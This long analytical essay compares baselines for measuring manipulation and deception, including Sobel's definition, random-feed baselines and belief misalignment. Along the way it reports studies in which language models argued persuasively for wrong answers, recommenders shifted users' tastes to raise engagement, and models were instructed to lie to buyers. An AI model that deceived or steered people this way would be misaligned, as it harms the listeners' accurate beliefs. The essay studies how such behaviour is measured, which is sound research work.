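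When Claude argued for the right answer, people chose it 89% of the time, compared with 85% for human persuaders. When Claude argued for the wrong answer, people chose it 46% of the time, compared with 35% for human persuaders. These agreement rates don't measure effects, because people who would have got the question wrong anyway also count as agreeing with a deceptive persuader. To estimate the effect, we can subtract the error rate of people who worked alone. If 30% of them got a typical question wrong, Claude would have increased wrong answers by 16 percentage points, and the human persuaders by only 5.

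The 10-point gap between Claude and the humans needs no such correction, because the study assigned people to both groups at random. That gap would be the right number for a company choosing between a chatbot and a paid salesman. Someone asking whether the chatbot misled its users would do better to compare them with the people who worked alone. Compared with that group, Claude made people more accurate when it argued for right answers and less accurate when it argued for wrong ones.

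### The random feed

An ordinary message is harder to define for a recommender system, because the system's whole output is a choice of what to show. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues dealt with this by using a random recommender in place of their omniscient user. They called the resulting changes in taste *natural preference shifts*.

They chose a random feed as the baseline because it removes the recommender's purposes from the comparison. A random feed still shows users only a small part of what is available, and what users see still affects them, but no system has chosen that part to achieve something.

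With this baseline, the distance D is how much more users value the items they choose than they would have valued the same items after a random feed.

Carroll and colleagues tested the measure on simulated users, because nobody can look up a real person's preferences to check the answer. These users tended to adopt whatever tastes were convenient given what they expected to see next. The researchers also made users with certain tastes more predictable, and therefore easier to keep engaged, so that a recommender would benefit from moving users toward those tastes. A recommender trained for long-term engagement did this, moving a group of users who started with similar tastes to a single, quite different set of tastes.

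The researchers then trained a second recommender to maximize the sum of three quantities: the value of the chosen items by the users' current tastes, which is engagement; their value by the users' initial tastes; and their value by the tastes that the random feed would have produced. The results were:

| Value of the chosen items by | Trained for engagement only | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
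| Current tastes (engagement) | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial tastes | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Random-feed tastes | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Combined score | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Engagement fell by about 30%, which Carroll and colleagues considered slight, though a platform that sells advertising might disagree. The combined score rose from 6.33 to 16.05. Subtracting the third row from the first gives D, which fell from 8.58 to 0.71. Users of the first recommender had come to enjoy things they would, on balance, have slightly disliked if a random feed had formed their tastes. Users of the second enjoyed things they would have enjoyed almost as much with tastes formed by a random feed.

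Part of the second recommender's improvement on the combined score was inevitable, because the researchers trained it on that score. The experiment shows that a recommender can stay near a baseline without losing most of its engagement, at least in a small simulated world. It provides little evidence about whether the random feed is the right baseline.

The table also shows that D isn't a true distance, because it can be negative. With initial tastes as the baseline, the second recommender's D is 5.28 − 6.21, or −0.93. The formula adds gains and losses with their signs, so a shift in one direction on Monday can cancel an opposite shift on Tuesday, and a user whose tastes had changed a great deal could end with a D of zero. Taking the absolute value of each term before adding would prevent this.

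The simulated users' tastes also changed under the random feed. They spread out and drifted, mostly toward the opposite end from where the engagement-driven recommender had moved them. The "natural" course was therefore also the product of a particular feed. A random feed also depends on the catalogue it is drawn from. If four fifths of a platform's videos are about celebrities, about four fifths of a random feed will be too, so whoever fills the catalogue largely determines the baseline.

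For real users, the platform would also have to predict what a random feed would have done to them. Using tastes estimated from past clicks, Carroll and colleagues scored one engagement-driven recommender at 7.17, when its true combined score was 3.36. They still ranked it below the penalized one. Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objectives avoid this step by removing the incentive to influence tastes, so nobody needs to measure the influence.

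### Who picks the neutral message

The main objection to this baseline is that no message is neutral. Patients can make different choices depending on whether they are told a treatment's survival rate or its fatality rate, even though both are accurate. A writer can give both, but one has to come first. Search results need an order, and a consent form's box has to start ticked, start unticked or require a choice. If every version influences people, whoever chooses the version that counts as having no influence has a great deal of control over the result.

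Suppose a fund manager's pitch leaves a client 70% confident that a fund will beat the market. A regulator's leaflet would have left her 45% confident, and the industry's standard brochure 65%. With a tolerance of 10 percentage points, the pitch is manipulative compared with the leaflet but acceptable compared with the brochure. The manager will probably think the brochure is the ordinary message.

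AI developers who test their own models are in the manager's position, because more persuasive cards make the model look safer. Nothing suggests that the Google DeepMind researchers chose their cards for this reason, and the weak finance cards made their model look worse. They also published the text of the cards so that readers can judge them. Publishing the control before running the experiment would be even better, because it would stop anyone from trying several controls and reporting the most flattering one.

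Even if no wording is perfectly neutral, some wordings can still be better than others, and the choice between them may not matter. If ten reasonable leaflets would leave a patient between 0.55 and 0.62, and a salesman leaves her at 0.90, researchers don't need to decide which leaflet is neutral. They can find out how much the choice matters by trying several controls. The problem is serious when ordinary messages have very different effects, as they normally do in politics and often do in investment.

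One reply is to average over many messages. If message i would leave the listener at p_i, and has weight w_i, with the weights adding up to 1, the baseline becomes

b = Σ_i w_i p_i

Averaging over many messages removes the quirks of any single wording, but not a bias that the messages share. If every hospital quotes survival rates, the average leaflet does too. Someone also has to choose the weights. Weighting messages by how often people see them gives the most influence to the campaign with the most money. If every message counts equally, a campaign can increase its share by printing several slightly different versions of its leaflet.

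The average may also be far from the result of any actual message. Suppose half of the messages about a tax would leave a voter at 0.20 and the other half at 0.80. The average is 0.50, so with a tolerance of 0.10, every ordinary message fails the test. Flagging only messages that take the voter outside the range ordinary messages produce would avoid this, but then a chatbot that moved every voter in the country to 0.79 would pass.

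Averaging over opposite sides is more promising. Google DeepMind's researchers randomised which side each participant's cards favoured, so they could in principle average the final beliefs of people whose cards supported a policy and people whose cards opposed it. This average would be a rough substitute for a balanced control, and it would need no new data. It would still differ from showing people both sets of cards, because someone who reads both sides can weigh one argument against the other.

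If the average is taken over current messages, it will also shift as they change. Suppose a typical sales pitch leaves buyers at 0.50, and each year sellers push buyers 0.08 further than the previous year's average. Every pitch passes a test with a tolerance of 0.10, but after five years buyers are at 0.90. Fixing the set of comparison messages at a particular date prevents this, but the leaflets then go out of date when the evidence changes. The same worry applies to the argument that AI persuasion should be compared with what it displaces, because worse existing advocacy would let an AI system manipulate people more and still pass.

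Another reply is to let the listener choose the source to compare with the AI. Before the conversation, researchers ask each person where they would otherwise have looked for an answer, such as a hospital website, a newspaper or a friend. They then randomly assign the person to that source or the AI. They compare people who named the same source, since readers of different newspapers, for example, differ in other ways. No one else has to decide what is neutral, and the result roughly shows how the AI's effect differs from that of the source it displaced.

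A trial by Luettgau and colleagues, which Hackenburg and colleagues cite, compared conversational AI with self-directed internet searches and found that both increased political knowledge equally. A search engine still sets the order of the results, but the reader decides what to look up and what to open.

Researchers would need to ask people for their choice before they have used the system much, because someone who has used a chatbot every day for a year may name another product from the same company or sources that the chatbot recommended. Asking early enough will become harder as more people use such systems for most of their questions.

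A more basic problem is that people choose bad sources. Suppose a woman's favourite newsletter would leave her 90% sure that a herbal remedy will cure her, when the evidence supports about 5%. The test flags an honest doctor who brings her down to 10%, because that is 80 points from her chosen baseline, but it passes a salesman who leaves her at 90%.

The second form of the test, which counts only movement away from the evidence, clears the doctor because she has brought the patient 80 points closer to it. But it also clears the salesman, because he leaves the patient no further from the evidence than her newsletter would have. Under this rule, a speaker may mislead people as badly as their usual sources do, so people with the worst sources get the least protection.

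## Comparing with the most accurate message available

The broker who warned a client about a fraudulent fund and then misled her about fees could have told her the truth about both. The message she heard was worse than that one, even though it was better than silence.

The best-message baseline compares a speaker's message with the most accurate one they could have given. It suits speakers who know more than their listeners, such as doctors, brokers and AI systems that people consult, because they can't pass just by leaving the listener better informed than silence or a competitor would have. They pass if nothing they could have said would have given the listener more accurate beliefs.

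### Sobel's definition

The economist Joel Sobel (2020), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, gave the idea a formal definition. A sender observes the true state of the world, θ, and chooses a message from a set M. The receiver hears the message m and assigns a probability μ(θ′ | m) to each possible state θ′. The message m is deceptive if M contains another message n, with μ(θ | n) > 0, such that

μ(· | m) = p μ(· | n) + (1 − p) ρ

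Here p is a weight of at least 0 and less than 1, and ρ is a set of beliefs that gives the true state zero probability. After m, the listener's beliefs are a mix of what she would have believed after n and something completely wrong. The condition on n excludes listeners whom no message could persuade that the truth is possible.

An equivalent version uses ratios. The message m is deceptive if it produces different beliefs from n and, for every state θ′ that n leaves possible,

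μ(θ | m) / μ(θ | n) ≤ μ(θ′ | m) / μ(θ′ | n)

So sending m instead of n must reduce the probability of the truth by at least as large a factor as it reduces the probability of anything false.

Suppose a landlord knows that a flat's boiler is faulty, and a prospective tenant wonders whether it is. The landlord can say nothing, mention that an engineer came last month, or show her the engineer's report.

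| Message | Her probability that it is faulty | That it is sound | p, compared with the whole truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1/3 |
| Partial truth | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5/9 |
| Whole truth | 0.9 | 0.1 | n/a |

The partial truth brings her 20 points closer to the truth than silence does, but it is still deceptive. Her beliefs after it are a weighted average of the beliefs the report would have produced (weight 5/9) and certainty that the boiler is sound (weight 4/9). This gives a probability of 5/9 × 0.9 = 0.5 that the boiler is not sound and 5/9 × 0.1 + 4/9 = 0.5 that it is. The report leaves her with a 10% doubt, but it is not deceptive because the landlord had nothing better to show her.

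With only two states, the definition is easy to turn into a test with a tolerance. Let q(n) be the probability the listener would give the truth after message n, with q, as before, her probability after the actual message. The test flags the message when

max q(n) − q > τ

where the maximum is over all the messages in M. Sobel's definition sets τ at zero.

### Silence and sceptical listeners

The definition treats silence like any other message in M. Silence can deceive, as in the landlord's case, or be the best message available. The definition also gives no special role to the listener's prior, because it compares only the beliefs that different messages would produce.

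Sobel considered using the prior as the benchmark but saw two faults in it. A listener might end up with beliefs worse than her prior whatever the speaker says, and the speaker would then count as deceiving her without having had any influence. Every available message might also leave her worse off than her prior, so the speaker couldn't avoid deceiving her. This might happen with a buyer who treats anything a salesman says, and even his silence, as a bad sign.

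Under Sobel's definition, nobody can deceive a listener who ignores them. If she would believe the same thing after every message, no other message would have made her beliefs more accurate. This seems right, although it gives an odd advantage to a speaker who has lied so often that she has stopped listening. His current lies don't count as deceptive, though his earlier ones may.

A speaker with finitely many messages can also always avoid deceiving. If a message is deceptive, there is a better one, and if that one is deceptive, there is a better one still. No message can repeat in this sequence, so it must end at a message that no other message beats. With infinitely many messages, the sequence might never end, as when successive messages would raise the listener's probability to 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on. A chatbot with a limit on the length of its answers has an enormous but finite number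 of possible answers, so in principle it can always avoid deceiving.

The message that produces the most accurate beliefs may itself be false. Sobel defines a lie by the accepted meaning of the words, and deception by what the listener ends up believing. If readers of recommendation letters all expect exaggeration, calling a good student "outstanding" may give them an accurate impression. Calling her "good" would then be honest but deceptive, because they would take it to mean she is mediocre. Anyone who finds this unacceptable can restrict M to true statements, but the baseline then becomes the best honest message, which may leave the listener with less accurate beliefs.

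### Deception and damage

Sobel keeps deception separate from *damage*, which concerns the listener's decision. A message is damaging if another available message would have led her to a decision that was better for her in the true state. With U for her payoff and y(m) for her decision after message m, this means that for some n

U(θ, y(m)) < U(θ, y(n))

Suppose that the tenant will turn the flat down if she thinks the boiler is at least 40% likely to be faulty, and that turning it down is the right decision. The partial truth deceives her without damaging her, because she turns the flat down, as she would have after seeing the report. Silence deceives her and also damages her, because it leads her to take the flat. Some deception may even be kind, as when a doctor holds back the details of a terminal diagnosis.

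When there are more than two states, it can be unclear which of two messages is closer to the truth. Suppose a patient's chest pain comes from a muscle strain, and a doctor can send either of two messages:

| Her probability for | After message n | After message m |
|---|---|---|
| Muscle strain (true) | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Acid reflux | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Heart trouble | 0.2 | 0 |

Message m lowers the probability of the truth, but it also correctly rules out heart trouble. By Sobel's ratio test, m isn't deceptive compared with n, because the probability of heart trouble fell by a larger factor than the probability of a strain did.

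Message m is worse than n for some patients and better for others, depending on how much they value treating each cause. Suppose the patient can choose only one treatment, which helps only if it fits the cause. If she values the right treatment equally whatever the cause, she correctly treats the strain after n and wrongly treats reflux after m. But suppose she values treating real heart trouble three times as much as treating a real strain, and treating real reflux half as much. Then she would wrongly treat her heart after n (0.2 × 3 = 0.6, against 0.5 for the strain) and correctly treat the strain after m (0.4, against 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for reflux).

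Sobel proved that when each state has one right action and every other action is worth nothing, a deceptive message never serves the listener better than the message that beats it. He also proved that for any message that isn't deceptive, some listener facing this kind of decision would do better with it than with any alternative.

He also defined *strong deception*, which requires the better message to raise the listener's belief in the true state and leave the proportions among the false states unchanged. A strongly deceptive message is no better than that alternative for any listener who acts sensibly on her beliefs, whatever she wants. Such messages are rare when there are three or more states.

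In a later talk, *On the Relation Between Damage and Deception*, Sobel (2023) matched a family of definitions to kinds of decision. If someone is deciding whether to buy a product, only the total probability that it is good enough matters. If they are choosing among several products, the ratio test is the right one. Anyone testing for manipulation would therefore need to know what the listener is deciding, or else use the definition of strong deception and miss a good deal of manipulation.

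The talk also applied the framework to cases from the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising, and named the alternative message in each. The company Machinima paid people to put Xbox footage in their videos and asked them not to mention the payments. The alternative was to disclose the payments or not to make them. For a pomegranate juice whose maker claimed it could prevent heart disease, the alternative was a complete description of the evidence or an advertisement about something else. In cases like these, finding a better message is not difficult, but finding the best one may be.

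### How much a speaker has to say

Almost anything a person says could be a little more informative, and Sobel himself wrote that his definition might permit "too much" deception.

Researchers who grade language models disagree about which omissions count as deception. The grading rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) exempt a model that shortens an answer, protects private information or openly declines to say something. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) counts omission as a mechanism of deception, including missing context and unstated uncertainty, along with the misleading selection of true evidence. Under Sobel's definition, all of these practices are deceptive whenever a fuller answer was available and would have left the listener closer to the truth. That seems too harsh on a doctor who won't discuss another patient's illness. Excluding messages that the speaker has no right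 to send would solve this case, but someone would then have to decide which messages those are.

Alempaki, Burdea and Read (2021), in *Deceptive Communication*, adopted Sobel's comparison with other available messages and tested how people treat different kinds of deception. In their game, a segment on a wheel was red or blue, and the sender earned more if the receiver guessed red. Senders who knew it was blue could tell the truth or use one alternative, which depended on their group: a direct lie, a claim not to know, silence, or the statement that red had been more likely than blue, which was true of the wheel as a whole.

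The first experiment had 1,210 senders. After adjusting for differences in their beliefs and backgrounds, senders were 13 percentage points more likely to use the partial truth, and 12.5 points more likely to use silence, than others were to use the direct lie. In a separate pilot survey, 201 people rated the direct lie as the most deceptive, followed by feigned ignorance, the partial truth and silence. They rated all four as more deceptive than the truth.

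So people seem to regard silence and partial truth as somewhat deceptive when the speaker could have told the truth, which supports Sobel. But the ratings don't simply follow the effect on the listener. Receivers found the partial truth more persuasive than feigned ignorance, yet survey participants rated feigned ignorance as more deceptive, presumably because it is false.

Time is another difficulty. Suppose the landlord's partial truth takes two minutes to explain and the engineer's report takes 42. The extra 40 minutes would bring the tenant 40 points closer to the truth. If a minute of her time is worth more to her than one point of accuracy, she is better off with the short version. The test can allow for this by choosing the message that maximizes

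q(n) − κ t(n)

where t(n) is the time that message n takes and κ is the accuracy she would give up to save a minute. She should be the one to set κ, since a speaker with something to hide will tend to think her time is very valuable. A simpler method is to compare a two-minute message only with other two-minute messages, but this puts no pressure on a speaker who should have taken longer.

Sobel's definition counts a message as deceptive even when revealing the truth would have been expensive for the speaker, as it is for an able worker who could prove her ability only by paying for a long education. In the later talk he warned that restrictions on deception may harm both sides if disclosure costs enough to drive firms out of business. It is probably best to let the test flag such messages and consider cost as an excuse afterwards, because if M excluded costly messages from the start, a firm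 could pass the test by making the truth expensive to tell.

### Manipulation without false beliefs

Sobel set out to define deception, but much manipulation doesn't deceive anyone. Suppose a casino sends a man a free-bet offer late at night, when it knows he is least able to resist. He knows the odds exactly and expects to lose. No other message would have made his beliefs more accurate, so the offer doesn't count as manipulation under this baseline.

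The definition of damage does better here, because it doesn't require y(m) to be a sensible response to the man's beliefs. If he would have gone to bed after a different message, or after none, the offer was damaging. But like task regret, it flags honest advice that turns out badly, and it requires a measure of what is good for the listener.

The definition of deception also applies to speakers whom few people would call manipulative. A teacher who picks the second-best explanation of fractions leaves her pupils further from the truth than the best explanation would have. Sobel informally describes deception as a deliberate attempt to induce incorrect beliefs, but the formula does not distinguish such an attempt from a poor choice of words.

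### Putting a price on deception

Later economists have asked what happens when deceiving people carries a penalty for the speaker, such as guilt, fines or lost business. They have generally measured that penalty from other baselines.

*Communication with endogenous deception costs* (Eilat and Neeman, 2023) uses as its baseline the belief the listener would have formed if the speaker had sent the message the listener expected in the actual state. The paper argues that people can only be deceived relative to what they expect. In its example, the state is 1 with probability 1/3 and otherwise 0. The listener takes an action if he thinks state 1 is at least 50% likely, and the speaker gets a payoff of 1 whenever the listener does.

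If deception carries no penalty, the listener ignores the speaker, who gets nothing. If the penalty equals the distance between the two beliefs, the speaker can credibly reveal the state every time, because pretending that state 0 is state 1 would gain her 1 and incur a penalty of 1. Revealing the state gives her an average payoff of 1/3.

If the penalty for deception is infinite, she can do better still by being predictably vague. She always sends the favourable message in state 1 and sends it half the time in state 0. State 1 is then exactly 50% likely after the favourable message, so the listener acts, and her average payoff rises to 2/3. The listener is wrong a third of the time, which is no better than if he had heard nothing.

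She never deceives him under Eilat and Neeman's definition, because she does exactly what he expects. She does deceive him under Sobel's definition when she sends the favourable message in state 0, since the other message would have told him the truth. Sobel's answer seems better for a test of manipulation, because under Eilat and Neeman's definition an industry could make its vagueness acceptable by making it customary.

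Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, priced lying and deception separately. Their sender wants the listener's estimate to be high and maximizes

P(r) − (c/2)(r − s − x)² − (e/2)(P(r) − E[θ | s])²

Here r is the report, P(r) is the listener's estimate after it, and s is what the sender privately knows. The gap between what the sender knows and what the available language can express is x. On a job application, for instance, s might be the applicant's real ability and s + x her grades, which depend partly on luck. The weight c penalizes departing from the literal truth, and e penalizes leaving the listener with an estimate different from the sender's. The baseline for deception is therefore what the sender believes, even if no available message could have conveyed it.

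A higher penalty for lying reduces exaggeration, but it also makes reports less informative, because applicants stick more closely to their grades, which partly reflect luck. A higher penalty for deception has the opposite effects. Applicants correct for luck, so employers respond more strongly to their reports, which makes exaggeration more tempting. But employers expect the exaggeration and subtract it.

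If the penalty for lying shrinks almost to zero while the penalty for deception stays fixed, the receiver learns nearly everything the sender knows, but the sender's exaggeration and resulting loss grow without limit. Bertomeu and Cheynel found that penalizing deception heavily while tolerating some lying achieves the same accuracy with a limited loss to the sender. An extra penalty for reports that are both untrue and misleading can reduce that loss almost to zero.

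These results favour judging messages by the beliefs they produce rather than by their literal truth. But they depend on listeners knowing how much to discount messages. In the wheel experiments, Alempaki and colleagues found that receivers largely took messages at face value and were most likely to guess red after a direct lie. Exaggeration misleads such listeners even when a more experienced audience would discount it.

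### The skill of the speaker

The set M depends on who is speaking. Suppose a nurse and an AI system each give a patient the same explanation, which leaves her 60% confident of something true. The nurse could not have explained it any better, but the system could have found an analogy that would have left her 90% confident. With a tolerance of 10 points, the nurse passes and the system fails, although their words had the same effect on the patient.

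There is some reason to judge each speaker by the most accurate message that speaker could have given. People expect more from a specialist than from a passer-by, and an AI system can often give a better explanation with almost no extra effort. But this baseline also lets a developer make its system look less deceptive by leaving it bad at explaining things. Judging every speaker by what a competent professional could have said would remove that incentive, though it would also excuse a system that could easily have done much better.

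Skill also affects how the speaker judges the messages. Sobel's definition depends on how the speaker expects the listener to react, so it doesn't count a clumsy speaker whose careful explanation backfires as deceptive. An effect-based test uses the listener's actual reaction instead. The expected and actual reactions can differ a great deal for most speakers, but would be nearly the same for a superhuman predictor.

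Bertomeu and Cheynel mention that a better salesperson or writer may produce a more favourable impression from the same facts. That skill will often let them explain the facts well too, so the most persuasive speakers may face the strictest baseline.

That baseline is harder to enforce because someone has to search for the best message, and an examiner less skilled than the speaker may not find it. Suppose a system leaves a listener at 0.65 when its best message would have left her at 0.90, but the best message the examiner can think of would have left her at 0.70. The examiner sees a shortfall of 5 points instead of the real 25, and passes the system.

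## Comparing with full information

People who complain that a speaker misled them usually mean that they ended up wrong about something, so it seems natural to compare their beliefs directly with the facts, as the full-information baseline does.

Comparing with full information avoids several problems with the other baselines. Nobody has to choose a neutral leaflet or search for the best message. A nurse and an AI system that leave a patient with the same belief get the same result, regardless of their skill. The standard also doesn't loosen when everyone else's advocacy gets worse or when the listener has bad sources. The salesman who left a woman 90% sure of a herbal remedy passed when the baseline was her favourite newsletter, but he fails here because the evidence supports only about 5% confidence.

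For a claim that is either true or false, let v be 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The simplest test flags the message when

|v − q| > τ

But measuring only how far the listener ends up from the truth is unfair to speakers who help. The pharmacist who lowered a man's confidence in a useless supplement from 90% to 70% left him 0.7 from the truth, so she fails at any ordinary tolerance. She passes if the test counts only movement away from the truth, because he started 0.9 away and her score is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2.

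### Belief misalignment

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, extended this idea to whole conversations. Their measure, *belief misalignment*, covers several facts at once. If φᵢ is the truth about fact i, bᵢ(0) is the listener's belief before the conversation, bᵢ(n) is her belief at the end, and n is the number of times the speaker spoke, then

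R = (1/n) × ( Σᵢ |φᵢ − bᵢ(n)| − Σᵢ |φᵢ − bᵢ(0)| )

The score compares how far the listener's final belief is from the truth with how far her prior was. A positive score means that she ended up further from the truth than she began.

Suppose a buyer wants to know whether a house has a garage, a basement and a garden. It has a garage and a garden but no basement.

| | Garage | Basement | Garden | Total distance from the truth |
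|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Before the conversation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| After an honest seller | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| After a dishonest seller | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.4 |

The honest seller changed the buyer's beliefs by 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.9 in total, bringing them 0.9 closer to the truth. The dishonest seller also changed them by 0.9, but moved them 0.9 further from the truth. A test that measured only the amount of change would give both sellers the same score. If each seller spoke three times, the belief misalignment scores would be −0.3 for the honest seller and 0.3 for the dishonest one.

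Abdulhai and colleagues compared their measure with one of that kind, the average change in belief after each of the speaker's turns. They called this average "deceptive regret", although the 2024 definition of regret counted only changes that left the listener worse off. In one of their examples, a seller answers every question about a house truthfully and the buyer ends up right about all five features. The seller's deceptive regret is 2, near the top of the usual range of 0 to 2.5, because the buyer started with two mistakes and changed her mind several times along the way. The belief misalignment score is −0.67, which correctly indicates that the seller helped.

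The formula has two easily fixed weaknesses. It divides by n, so a seller can lower the score by padding the conversation. Lies that add 1 to the buyer's distance from the truth score 0.5 if the seller speaks twice but only 0.1 if the seller speaks ten times. The formula also adds up changes across facts, so an improvement on one can offset a deception about another, as with the broker who exposed a fraud and lied about fees. Leaving out the division and counting only the facts on which the listener's beliefs became less accurate would fix both weaknesses.

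### How well it matches people's judgments

To compare measures of deception, Abdulhai and colleagues had language models talk to each other in four tasks. In three of them one model sold a house, gave nutrition advice or raised money for a charity, and in the fourth two models bargained over a set of items. Another model estimated the listener's beliefs as the conversation went on. Twenty people then rated the deceptiveness of 60 of the dialogues, 15 from each task, on a scale from 1 to 5. The measures correlated with these ratings as follows:

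| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | 0.788 |
| Size of belief change ("deceptive regret") | 0.738 |
| Share of statements a model judged deceptive | 0.672 |
| Share of statements a model judged false | 0.609 |
| A model's rating of how deceptive each statement was | 0.584 |

Both measures of the listener's beliefs did better than all three measures of the speaker's statements, which is some support for effect-based tests in general. The support for using the truth as the standard is much weaker, because the top two measures are only 0.05 apart. With 60 dialogues, a standard approximation gives 95% confidence intervals of roughly 0.67 to 0.87 for belief misalignment and 0.60 to 0.84 for the size of the change. A paired comparison could be more precise, since both measures were applied to the same dialogues, but the gap could easily be due to chance.

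The two measures should disagree most when an honest speaker corrects a badly mistaken listener, and largely agree when a speaker misleads someone who started out well informed. A better experiment would therefore include many honest corrections. If people rated these corrections as harmless, that would be good evidence that they care about the direction of the change as well as its size.

One of the study's own examples is a reason for caution about the scores. A charity worker talks about a planned community kitchen but never mentions that the charity hasn't yet helped 100 children, or that it lacks the team of staff and volunteers the donor imagines. Abdulhai and colleagues present the belief misalignment score of 0.25 as a success at detecting omissions, but the donor held both of those false beliefs from the start, so neither added to the score. The whole 0.25 came from two other mistakes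 that the belief-estimating model attributed to the donor. One was that the donor had stopped believing in the kitchen, which is hard to believe, since the worker had talked about little else and the donor was about to give $1.50.

The omissions didn't count because the reference was the donor's prior belief. For the same reason, belief misalignment doesn't classify the silent shop assistant as manipulative, just as the no-message test didn't. Comparing the listener's final belief only with the truth would classify the assistant as manipulative, but it would also flag the pharmacist.

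Abdulhai and colleagues also used the measure to train Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, rewarding it for low belief misalignment when selling houses. The trained model scored 0.11, compared with 0.49 for Meta's own instruction-following version, which the study reports as a 77.6% reduction. Its task success score fell from 0.53 to 0.40.

The 77.6% is hard to interpret because the researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, and the raw scores for this task ranged from about −1 to 0.5. A raw score of zero means that the buyer ended up no better or worse informed. If the rescaling was linear, zero corresponds to about 0.67, and both models would have left the average buyer closer to the truth than before. The training would then have made a helpful model more helpful, which is a good result, but calling it a 77.6% reduction in deception would be misleading.

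The results were stranger when the researchers changed the instructions. Another model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, scored 0.68 when selling houses without special instructions, 0.47 when told to lie to the buyer, and 0.75 when told to be honest. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that models may overcorrect when told to be truthful. The belief estimates may also have been unreliable, or the buyer, another language model, may have responded oddly to frank answers. Until someone works out which explanation is right, certifying a model on this score alone would be unwise.

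### Choosing the facts

The researchers made up the houses and charities in these tasks, so they could also decide what was true. In one nutrition example, they stipulated that cutting out all carbohydrates boosts energy. The nutritionist told the patient that this can cause short-term energy loss and that a balanced diet often works better. This counted as misleading, although a real nutritionist might say much the same. With real questions, someone has to write the answer key, and any mistakes in it become mistakes in the test. The writer therefore has some of the power of someone choosing a neutral leaflet. An answer key is easier to criticise than a leaflet, though, because a critic can point to evidence that an answer is wrong.

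The writer also has to decide which facts to include. Suppose a seller truthfully says that a house has many bathrooms, and the buyer, who needs many bedrooms, wrongly infers that it has those too. If the list of facts covers bathrooms but not bedrooms, the seller counts as having brought the buyer closer to the truth. If it covers both, the result depends on how much each belief changed. Abdulhai and colleagues mention this case but kept such connections between features out of their experiments because the connections would have made the human ratings less reliable.

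Some claims have no settled truth when the speaker makes them. The patient in the earlier example would have given her treatment a 40% chance of working if her doctor had said nothing, and an 80% chance with full information. Suppose the doctor explains everything perfectly and she settles on 80%, but the treatment fails. Measured against the outcome, the doctor has increased her error from 0.4 to 0.8, even though her estimate exactly matches what the facts supported at the time. It seems right to judge the doctor by those facts, so the standard for forecasts should be the probability that full information supports.

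If researchers know only the outcomes, they can average the distance between belief and outcome over many patients, but they have to choose the distance measure carefully. Suppose a treatment works for 80% of patients. If a doctor leaves every patient believing it has an 80% chance of working, the average absolute error is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. If the doctor leaves them all certain it will work, the average is only 0.2 × 1 = 0.20, so the overconfident doctor looks better. Squaring the errors reverses this, with averages of 0.16 for the honest doctor and 0.20 for the overconfident one. Belief misalignment uses absolute errors, which is reasonable when the speaker knows the fact in question, such as whether a house has a garage. Applied to forecasts, it would give better scores to speakers who make people too certain.

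### What informed citizens would think

Most political opinions can't be checked against a correct answer, but political scientists have a way to estimate what people would think if they knew more. The idea comes from a debate about what people's interests are. *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, a book by the political scientist Scott Althaus, cites Jane Mansbridge's proposal that interests are the preferences people would have with perfect information, including the hindsight they would gain by living through the results of each choice.

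Nobody can give survey respondents perfect information, so researchers compare those who know a lot about politics with similar people who know little. In a common version of the method, they fit a model such as

P(support) = F( a·x + k (b·x) )

Here x is a list of the respondent's characteristics, such as age, income and education, and k is their political knowledge, from 0 to 1. The weights a describe how those characteristics relate to opinion among people who know the least, and b describes how that relationship changes with knowledge. F turns the total into a probability. The researchers estimate a and b from the survey, then set k to 1 for everyone and recalculate the probabilities. Because b has a separate weight for each characteristic, knowledge can shift different people's opinions in opposite directions.

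Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter used this kind of procedure, as did Althaus. When Althaus applied it to policy questions from American surveys in 1988 and 1992, he found that differences in knowledge between groups could significantly distort survey measures of public opinion. The public could look more progressive on some issues and more conservative on others than it would if everyone were well informed.

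Larry Bartels's *Uninformed votes* (1996) used a closely related method on surveys taken after six US presidential elections to test whether cues such as party labels let people who know little about politics vote as if they were fully informed. The cues were not enough. On average, a voter's probability of choosing a given candidate was about ten percentage points from the estimate for a fully informed voter with the same characteristics, and these differences did not cancel out across the electorate. In later simulations that extended his method, however, more knowledge mainly raised turnout and strengthened existing leanings, and the few changed votes largely averaged out.

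Bartels's figure is also useful for setting a tolerance. If the average voter is already about ten points from the informed estimate, a test that only checks whether people are within ten points of that estimate will flag many conversations that had no effect. This is another reason to subtract how far the listener would have been from the estimate without the conversation.

The method assumes that an uninformed person, once informed, would think as informed people with the same recorded characteristics already do. Suppose 70% of well-informed nurses in their forties support a health reform, and 50% of poorly informed ones do. The model attributes the 20-point difference to knowledge. But if the well-informed nurses are also more likely to come from political families, and the survey didn't record this, some of the difference comes from upbringing. Teaching the poorly informed nurses about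 the reform would then raise their support by less than 20 points.

"Fully informed" is also an overstatement. According to a student's reading notes, *bartels 1996 uninformed votes* (2007), Bartels measured knowledge by the interviewer's rating of the respondent on a five-point scale. A person at the top of that scale probably follows the news closely but is far from knowing every relevant fact. If a falsehood circulates mainly among people who follow the news, it becomes part of the baseline, and a chatbot that corrects it may fail the test.

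The estimated effect of information also depends on whom the analysis pools. Bartels later argued that better-informed people were less supportive of President George W. Bush's tax cuts. In *Were Bush tax cut supporters simply ignorant*, Lupia, Levine and colleagues repeated his analysis separately for different groups. As information rose, support fell significantly among liberals but rose, though more weakly, among conservatives. The pooled regression didn't allow for this difference, so it produced a single negative effect that was wrong for conservatives. A test based on the pooled result would have counted a message as improving a conservative's view when it moved her away from what informed conservatives thought.

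Even a well-built model estimates only what informed people with certain characteristics tend to think. It can show that a campaign moved a thousand voters away from the views that informed people like them tend to hold. It is much less useful for deciding whether a chatbot manipulated one particular voter, who may have good reasons for holding unusual views.

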